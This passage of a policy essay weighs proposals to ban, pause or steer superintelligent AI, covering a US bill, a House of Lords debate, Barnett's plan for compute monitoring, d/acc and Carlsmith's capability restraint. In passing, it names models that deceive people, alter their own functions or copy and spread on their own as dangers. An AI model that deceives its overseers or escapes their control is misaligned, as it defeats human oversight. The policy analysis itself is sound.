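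The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (republished in 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the statement. He denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the proposal fits the usual meaning of a moratorium, and it could last a very long time. Nobody is assigned to decide when scientists agree, and a stubborn minority could prevent a consensus for decades.

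Three of these sources are also less independent than they look. ControlAI supported Hunt in the Lords debate, and Miotti coauthored the paper on the three doctrines.

#### Where to draw the line

A government minister told the House of Lords on 26 January that people still dispute both the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An American bill shows why the definition matters. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or can easily be modified to do so. That could arguably have outlawed products already on sale. By 23 September, the sponsors had changed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders,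 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

Even with a perfect definition, developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. The bill therefore adds the pause on systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Ordinary chatbots can deceive people, so a court that read the ban literally might forbid much of the AI that Casar says he wants to keep.

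#### Lost benefits

In the Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Patel opposed a moratorium partly because of what AI could do for medicine. He cited protein folding, and said researchers needed AI to find out quickly how proteins cause or prevent disease. But AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a narrow system, and none of the four proposals would clearly forbid another like it. Advocates usually reply that people can have the cures without superintelligence.

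This reply was more convincing when most scientific AI was narrow. General-purpose models now do research too, so a pause on training better ones would delay any discoveries they would have made. The bill would impose such a pause, while the statement would let developers keep improving general models up to some undefined point short of superintelligence. The loss therefore depends a good deal on which proposal a government adopts, and how much delay to accept is partly a question of values.

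#### Enforcement

Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, like More, pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons. He believed that AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, and feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection about one-sidedness would apply to his proposal only if one side broke the agreement.

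Miotti disagrees with Markham about the facts. He points out that Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Miotti's argument is stronger for today's frontier models, because a terrorist group cannot hide the power supply they need.

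The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended Britain's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through the existing regulators for each sector. Lord Clement-Jones had argued earlier in the debate that this policy would fail for superintelligence, because nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. If he is right, inspectors have to monitor development itself. The American bill would enforce such oversight with prison terms of up to 20 years. Its sponsors don't trust promises like those of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each said they would halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to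 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

### How the option to halt could expire

Joy feared technologies that need only knowledge, but frontier AI still needs a vast industry. Miotti therefore thinks a ban could work, though he expects better algorithms and chips to shrink that industry until inspectors can no longer find it. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) examines how this might happen and whether governments that someday decide to restrain AI will still be able to.

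Barnett proposes that states forbid training runs above a threshold of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models. He wants to control training because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Governments therefore have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

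Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option to halt, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. The last five are more efficient algorithms, new approaches to AI that need far less computing power, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive and spread on its own. All five consist of knowledge or software, which people can copy.

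He thinks four current trends could close the window if they continue:

- AI chips are spreading to more countries, through smuggling and legal sales.
- Researchers keep publishing better ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters.
- AI companies are racing to automate their own research.
- Models are becoming more capable, and one of them may soon be dangerous.

Better algorithms add to the effect of the first two. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. In a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one, someone could train an equivalent model just as quickly on 10 chips. A threshold on computing power could work for years or fail much sooner, so Barnett would also restrict research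 that makes training more efficient.

In the most intrusive part of Barnett's plan, inspectors might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He defends this by saying that few people can advance the frontier, and that the rules should ideally cover only research that increases general capabilities. Interviews will achieve much less once AI does the research. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, and METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its use of AI. If that estimate is roughly right, some existing models may be close to meeting the definition, and governments could not safely leave them alone, as his plan assumes they can.

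Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first that is capable enough to be dangerous. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with five measures that fall well short of a halt:

1. Find and track existing AI chips, build location reporting into new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
2. Keep chip manufacturing in few hands, through export controls on the equipment.
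3. Develop monitors that can tell whether chips are training a model or only running one.
4. Require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors permanently at the companies.
5. Begin talks between the United States and China, for example by exchanging information about large data centres.

Someone who opposes a halt today could support most of these measures, because they keep a choice open while sacrificing fairly little. They do have a political drawback. Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies among his 15 dangers, but steering small customers toward rented computing power would give more business to the largest data centre owners, some of which are AI companies.

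The larger weakness is that the five measures mostly protect a government's ability to find and monitor chips. They would not stop algorithms from improving or prevent a company from training a dangerous model, and Barnett considers both almost impossible to reverse. His argument therefore supports stronger measures than he recommends, at least for anyone who thinks such a model is near. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley whom Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate a deal with China. He was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who had urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable but, as Fithian noted, had not offered to slow down Meta.

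## The case for steering what gets built and when

Advocates of steering believe that a technology will arrive whatever people decide, but they still care a great deal about when it comes, in what form, and what protection exists by then. They doubt that a halt can last, for much the same reasons as the opponents of restriction, but they deny that inventions have to come in a fixed order. Drago grants that nobody could have developed cyberdefence before there were networks to defend. But he thinks people at any given stage of technology can choose what to work on first, and can make a bigger shield, for example, without first making a bigger arrow.

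### Why the order matters

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and an effective defence in year 13, and each year between them carries a 5% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over those three years is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. If people delay the dangerous technology by two years and bring the defence forward by one, both arrive in year 12, which removes this risk without preventing either invention.

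| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 13 | 14% |
| Both two years later | Year 12 | Year 15 | 14% |
| Defence one year earlier | Year 10 | Year 12 | 10% |
| Danger two years later | Year 12 | Year 13 | 5% |
| Danger two years later, defence one year earlier | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0% |

A slowdown that delays the danger and the defence equally only postpones the risk. Developing the defence three years earlier would remove the gap between them without delaying the danger, which matters if nobody can make the other side wait.

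The example makes two assumptions that favour steering. The first is that the defence works perfectly. If it only cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of disaster over the next 20 years is 18%, which is higher than during the original gap. The second is that people can develop the defence before the dangerous technology exists. If defenders need to study the technology for three years first, delaying it until year 12 also delays the defence until year 15 and doesn't shorten the gap.

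### From active shields to defensive acceleration

Drexler faced this second difficulty in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his book contains the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. The main one was the "active shield", the immune system for the biosphere that Joy later attacked. Only assemblers could build such a shield, so assemblers had to come first. Drexler therefore wanted cooperating democracies to develop assemblers before anyone else and use their lead to finish the shields before anyone hostile or careless caught up. Until then, people would experiment with replicators only inside sealed laboratories. He would speed up the democracies' research and the design of shields, and slow the release of unrestricted assemblers. His plan requires that the democracies have a long enough lead and that everyone else can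 trust them with it.

In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil described an approach he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would give up particular designs and leave the rest of nanotechnology alone. His first example was a guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. His second was a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own instructions for copying. Under the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so a device that escaped and lost contact could not multiply. A bacterium can multiply without a server because it carries its own DNA. Kurzweil thought engineers might eventually add a similar safeguard to living cells by replacing their DNA.

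These rules would be much better at preventing accidents than attacks. A careful engineer loses little by following them, but someone who wants a runaway replicator will leave out the safeguards. To stop such people, Kurzweil relied on regulators, police surveillance and defences tailored to each technology, and he most wanted to speed up work on those defences.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general strategy differential technological development. He wanted to delay biological weapons and promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack with it. Anders Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others later proposed also advancing "low-risk substitutes", in a paper quoted in *Beyond Defensive Technology*. Vaccines don't make pathogens any harder to produce, but a good substitute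 gives people less reason to build the dangerous technology at all.

Drago hopes that AI that assists workers can substitute for AI that replaces them. He expects people to pay heavily for tools that keep them employable, but only while they still have wages to spend. He therefore wants such tools on the market before automation eliminates many jobs.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was replying to the effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm, but he thinks the pursuit of profit will not by itself choose the right direction. He would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack:

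- Against disease: air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
- Against hackers: security chips, safer operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove their citizenship without revealing who they are.
- Against deception: tools such as Community Notes, which shows corrections on social media that users with opposing politics both approve.
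- Against war and disaster: infrastructure that keeps working when international supply chains fail.

Buterin also requires that a defence not give more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland's mountains as an example. In his online polls, large majorities preferred delaying a very dangerous technology for ten years to letting somebody monopolize it, whichever monopolist he suggested. Drexler's plan looks much less attractive by this standard, because it gives one coalition a temporary monopoly.

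Some of these defences also answer Joy's objection that a defence has to be perfect and stop viruses nobody has seen before. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends because air filtering has already reduced transmission and about 60% of people follow simple precautions. Partial defences can be enough because their effects multiply. If each case would otherwise infect five people, filters that block 60% of transmission reduce that to two, and masks and isolation that block 60% of the remainder reduce it to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks. Air filters also don't have to be designed for a particular virus, so they can work on a new one from the first day, though they wouldn't stop a pathogen that spreads through food.

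### Adding brakes

In his 2023 essay, Buterin said little about slowing technology down, beyond a general appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Critics who worried about AI safety replied that his plan would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that if superintelligence might be only six years away, people would also have to slow its development. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in 2025 he proposed two ways to slow it.

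The first is legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Besides discouraging dangerous behaviour, that rule would strengthen defences by pushing companies and laboratories everywhere to secure their machines.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed a new approval every week. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. He considers both measures stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier. Like the two-year delay in the worked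 example, they help only if people use the time to finish the defences.

#### Carlsmith's capability restraint

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines capability restraint as the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, thinks people also need to be able to make more capable systems safe and judge how dangerous the next system will be.

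Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on parts of the floor. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime, a weak flashlight for finding it, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Standing still does not remove any slime, but the lamp is of little use if the explorers keep walking.

Restraint can come from a developer's own caution, from limits on its money, talent or computing power, from promises that others can check, from law, or from pressure such as boycotts. Carlsmith separates what one developer can do alone from what several must do together. While its lead lasts, a developer that is ahead can "burn" it by using the extra time to work on safety, much as Drexler wanted the democracies to do. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, but the developers still racing still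 pose the danger.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation. An aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise review each company's safety case before the company took its next dangerous step. This is much harder between rival countries. A reviewer might need to see secret algorithms, and the United States would fear that a Chinese member of the review body would pass them to a hidden project at home. Rivals can therefore agree more easily on a halt, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, than on how to approve further progress, which he calls green-lighting. He wants a system that can do both at every stage, because he doubts that a single long pause would hold.

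His doubt comes largely from improving algorithms, which also worry Peter Barnett. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power AI needs about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, though AI that does research could speed up their progress again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could gain at least a few years, and he expects those to be the most valuable years for safety research.

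#### What restraint costs

Even a perfectly run slowdown delays the benefits of safe AI. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom argued in 2026 that if we count only people now alive, the best slowdown lasts a few years at most, even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%. People die every year waiting for cures that superintelligence might bring, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling fast enough.

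Carlsmith accepts this kind of calculation, but his version favors waiting longer. He thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high and prefers 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. He also counts future generations, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that quite easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

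The same reasoning counts against demanding near-certainty about safety before development resumes, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* comes close to doing. Once another year of research removes less risk than the delay adds, prolonging the halt does harm, even without a scientific consensus.

Carlsmith worries most that restraining AI could concentrate power. An international system strong enough to restrain the United States and China might put AI development under a single project, or rely on one country's military dominance. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj similarly argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power would be dangerously powerful, so slowing AI reduces the total risk only if people choose the right mechanism. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states, and a clumsy restriction might provoke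 a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can restrain AI if the evidence gets worse. But he accepts that the costs of restraint could outweigh the benefits even while the risk from AI remains serious.

### Telling shields from weapons

All these plans assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, but the same technology is often both. A missile shield protects a country's citizens but also makes it safer for their government to attack others. Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wrote that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion but agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled. If so, fine-grained relinquishment will work only for the few dangerous designs that nobody needs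 for anything else.

Buterin admits that the line is blurred and that a technology's effect can change over time. He replies that people also disagree about whether a welfare state increases or reduces freedom, yet still find freedom a useful idea. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a perfect classification, but it doesn't help a funder decide about the missile shield. It is more practical to start with easy cases, such as air filters, which are hard to use in an attack. Designers can also try to build devices that work only when they are used for defence. *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers such devices, and Merkle's central server was an early attempt at something similar.

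*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (pt. 1)* goes further, arguing that accelerating defensive technology carries risks its supporters neglect and may do little about how great powers use these technologies. It recommends more work on political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and neutralize them. Buterin's list includes few such institutions, although an early warning of an outbreak does little good unless somebody has the authority and money to act on it.

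### Aiming at the wrong danger

Steering also requires people to recognize a danger years ahead, and the record in nanotechnology is discouraging. By 2004 Drexler himself thought nobody would have a good reason to build the machines that the Foresight guideline rules out. The rule probably gave up little, since nobody was close to building them. But public attention is limited, and Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* warns against wasting it on illusory problems. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was highly uncertain how to weigh the risks and benefits of accelerating atomically precise manufacturing, the kind of production Drexler had in mind. It also doubted how much policy research could achieve while experts disagreed about whether the technology was feasible.

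AI rules can go out of date much faster. A bill California considered in 2024 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and that costs for newer models were shifting from training to running them.

Mistakes about dates are less serious than mistakes about what is dangerous. Suppose that in the worked example people aim for both technologies to arrive in year 12, but the defence is equally likely to come a year early, on time or a year late. There is then a one-in-three chance of a year without the defence, which makes the average risk about 1.7%, still far below 14%. If people defend against the wrong technology, however, they don't reduce the risk from the dangerous one at all. This favours defences that are useful against many threats, such as clean air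 and secure computers. It also favours measures to slow development that governments can prepare now and apply later, when they know more.

### When safety work speeds up the danger

A safety programme can bring forward the danger as well as the defence. If the defence arrives in year 12 instead of year 13, but the danger arrives in year 9 instead of year 10, the gap between them is still three years and begins a year sooner. The programme shortens the gap only if it brings the defence forward by more than the danger, and that difference is hard to measure even afterwards.

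The problem is especially serious in AI. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do most of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. But a system good enough to do that work could probably also help build a more capable successor. Carlsmith acknowledges that people who fear such breakthroughs have a reason to stop traditional alignment research during a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead use the halt to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter humans.

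Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, probably longer than a halt would last. He would continue alignment research but combine it with restraint, so that a developer who learns how to build a more capable system does not have to build it immediately. This is a good reply if the restraint holds, but without it, a competitor may obtain a discovery from safety research and use it only to move faster.

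### Rivals who do not steer

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that Buterin's plan depends on people building only what meets his criteria, and on a culture that keeps rewarding them for it long after its founders are dead. Incentives may weaken that culture. Drago, who is more optimistic, admits that steering takes concentrated effort, a great deal of capital and a clear understanding of the problem.

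Rivals are a bigger obstacle to delaying dangerous technologies than to speeding up defences. Delay usually requires rivals to cooperate, or someone to force them to. Speeding up a defence requires nobody else's consent. For example, clean air protects a city from a pathogen even if the laboratory that released it ignored every rule. Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

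Carlsmith thinks cooperation may be easier than people assume. In his illustration, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise dominates the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60% and otherwise the rival dominates. If both hold back, the chance falls to 10% and they share influence. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since that lowers the risk of extinction and lets it dominate instead of its rival. But if it expects the rival to wait, and it values extinction at 0 and its own dominance at 1, then rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value it places on a shared future. Waiting is therefore better if it values a shared future at more than about 56% of its own dominance.

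Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side does best by matching the other, so a government that declares its rival bound to cheat may help cause the race it fears. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by rushing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith's numbers are only illustrative, and he accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. The other side must then rely on persuasion, coercion or defences that are ready in time.

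## Would someone else build it anyway?

When one group gives up a technology, the effect depends on how soon another group develops it. A month's delay is hardly worthwhile, but thirty years may be long enough to build a defence or change the law. Opponents of restriction usually expect the delay to be short. Their best evidence is that inventors have often had rivals working on the same thing.

### Lists of independent inventions

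In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection. Ogburn thought the main cause of invention was the knowledge and tools a society already has. People had always wanted faster transport and fewer infant deaths, but they had lacked the knowledge to achieve them. Once a society had both boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them.

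Ogburn thought a critic's list of inventions that only one person made would prove little, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, and he regarded single discoveries as the exceptions that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

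The condition about attention matters for policy because a government can seldom take back knowledge or tools, but it can change how many people work on a problem by funding the work or forbidding it. Someone can therefore accept everything Merton wrote and still expect a restriction to delay a discovery.

Ogburn and Thomas also gave dates, which show how long the second discoverer took. Of the first 17 entries on their list, mostly from astronomy, ten give the same year for every discoverer. For example, four people found sunspots in 1611. But five entries have dates more than 15 years apart, although some of those dates are doubtful. Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter, as did Laplace in 1796. If Laplace had been the only other person able to have the idea, silencing Kant would have delayed it by 41 years.

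### How common duplication is

Famous cases prove that duplication happens, but they can't show how often. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count duplicates across whole populations of projects, papers or patents. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, selected about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently.

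| Sample | Duplicates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% | Clancy |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Clancy |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate | Clancy |
| US patents, from official disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | 0.02% | Clancy |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 55% with several efforts; 38% with several successes or near-successes | Potter |

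The figure for patents is low partly because a dispute arises only when both inventors apply. Someone who finds an existing patent will usually drop the project and leave no record. Potter's figures also depend on many judgements about what to count. He included a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor probably could not have built, but tried to leave out copies, such as the rubber process that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

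Even with those uncertainties, the gap between about 3% and 38% is too large to ignore. Both writers explain it mostly by importance, saying that many people try to solve a problem when they can see that it matters. Between 1786 and 1831, for example, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper. Similarly, in the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

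Clancy calculates that if the first discoverer gave up and somebody else had a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody would make it within 20 years would be between 54% and 67%. With a yearly chance of 10%, which he thinks plausible for an important idea, it falls to 12%. This is the same calculation as for many independent groups, with years in place of groups, and it assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. He concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge don't depend on particular discoverers, but that the smaller ideas branching from them do.

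On this evidence, one company that stops developing frontier AI will probably not delay it for long. Everybody in the field knows that better models are valuable, and several companies are already trying to build them. A biologist who privately notices an obscure way to make a virus more dangerous has a much better chance of delaying its development by not pursuing it, since perhaps nobody else is looking. But if she campaigns publicly for a ban on that work, she also tells other people that the method is worth looking for.

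### Inventions that nobody made

Any list of inventions leaves out those that people could have made but didn't. This matters because frequent duplication is compatible with many missed opportunities. Suppose that all possible inventions are equally easy and that inventors' successes fall among them at random, with an average of *m* successes for each. The share that nobody makes is e<sup>−*m*</sup>. Among those that somebody makes, the share with more than one independent inventor is

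1 − *m*/(e<sup>*m*</sup> − 1)

Potter's 38% corresponds to an *m* of about 0.9. At that average, about 41% of the possible inventions have no inventor at all.

The true share could be lower, because inventors often give up when a rival succeeds, which hides would-be duplicates. It could also be higher, because some possible inventions attract far fewer people than others. The 41% figure is therefore not an estimate of the true share, but the calculation shows why a long list of duplicates cannot establish that every possible invention finds an inventor.

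The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) draws a bolder conclusion from the same history. He argues that if inventions converge as biological species do, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found from Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue that inventors were nearly interchangeable. That finding is a good reason to doubt that one inventor's refusal changes much. But it is little evidence about the effect of a law that stops all inventors at once, because the law would stop the replacements too.

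The lists are even less informative about the form an invention takes. A historian who counts two devices as the same invention has to ignore the differences between them. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons invented different types of steam turbine within two years of each other in the 1880s. Sometimes inventors do arrive at the same form. Barnett and colleagues point to Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who in 1886 independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Chemistry left them few good alternatives. An AI developer has more choice about what a system may do by itself and who controls it, so a list of independent inventions cannot show whether AI will assist workers or replace them.

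### People who could not copy each other

For a more direct test, Barnett and colleagues compare civilizations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spaniards had been out of contact for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public plazas, used currency, understood zero, and had monarchs with tax officials and standing armies. They infer from this that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

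These similarities are impressive evidence that many inventions would arrive anyway, but the same comparison counts against the company's claim that they arrive in roughly the same order. Mesoamericans used a zero centuries before Europeans did, yet they had no iron when the Spaniards arrived with steel swords and guns. After 10,000 years of separation, the two sides had many of the same inventions but had developed some of them thousands of years apart.

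Drago's example is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost straight. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. Llamas lived in the Andes, far from Mesoamerica, so the handcart is his better argument. The toys show that people on both sides of the Atlantic thought of the wheel, but in Mesoamerica the idea was not enough to make people build carts.

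Societies have also lost technologies. In the second century BC, Greeks built a geared device to calculate the movements of the heavens, and according to Drago nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century. He adds that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Engineers learned to make other kinds of concrete before anyone knew how the Romans had made theirs.

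A determinist can answer that every technology arrives eventually. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, which is a fair objection to any prediction without a date. He also objects that Mexico City has cars because it borrowed the wheel, which does not show that the Aztecs would have developed the wheel themselves. But delays of a thousand years are much less likely now. The ancient world had few people who could build such a device and poor means of preserving what they knew, whereas millions of researchers today can read a result within hours of its publication.

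Two interruptions in modern science are therefore more relevant than the ancient cases. The First World War largely cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in a study Clancy describes, found that the share of scientists' citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. Each year of the war, the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike, so the two groups were working on increasingly different things instead of duplicating each other's research.

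During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone he could think of in America about it before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on it. Clancy doubts that such cases made a large difference to mathematics as a whole, since the number of papers and citations changed little after the Soviet collapse. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the border, or both sides had found them. Still, the divergence suggests that when rivals stop reading each other's work, one may take decades to find what the other already knows. Secrecy could delay a dangerous discovery in the same way, if nobody steals it.

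### Early choices that last

Barnett and colleagues' most recent example is GPT-4. They use the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia to estimate that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The short gap shows how fast a company can move when the hardware exists and it is willing to pay, but it doesn't show how soon someone else would have trained such a model if OpenAI hadn't.

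Drago thinks several decisions that were hardly inevitable brought general-purpose AI decades closer. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed, and set off an investment boom. The estimate of decades is hard to defend, because other companies might have made similar choices a few years later. But even a few years would matter to anyone trying to prepare safeguards.

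Early choices can also fix a technology's form for much longer than they hasten or delay its arrival. Economists call this path dependence. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traced a well-documented case, the width of railway track, in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* (2009). George Stephenson built his early lines with rails about 4 feet 8 inches apart, as on the colliery wagonways he knew near Newcastle, and engineers in Britain and abroad copied him. Isambard Kingdom Brunel preferred about 7 feet for the Great Western Railway because he wanted faster and steadier trains.

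In 1845 a royal commission tested the two systems, and Brunel's engines performed better. The commissioners still favoured Stephenson's width because Britain already had about 1,900 miles of it and fewer than 300 miles of Brunel's. Every new mile made a change more expensive. The Great Western converted the last of its broad track in 1892. Most of the world's railways still use Stephenson's width, which began as a local custom in coal mines.

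Somebody would surely have built railways without Stephenson, but the rails might well have been farther apart. *Differential Technology Development* describes several ways a technology that arrives early can shape later ones. It attracts investment, sets standards, gathers users who are reluctant to switch, and influences the laws that later inventions have to obey. If the same happens with AI, the first widely used systems could matter for a long time even if their arrival was inevitable.

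How a change happens can matter as much as whether it happens. *Water Above the Ocean* compares how Britain's colonies became independent, and takes the view that all of them would have left the empire eventually. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, but in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom stated the long-run case for inevitability in his technological completion conjecture, published in 2009. He conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

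The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not require people to build any particular machine. If two technologies can both cure a disease, developing either one is enough. Bostrom also does not specify when capabilities would arrive, in what order, or who would get them first. Of the four claims people make when they call a technology inevitable, his conjecture covers only arrival, and only for important basic capabilities.

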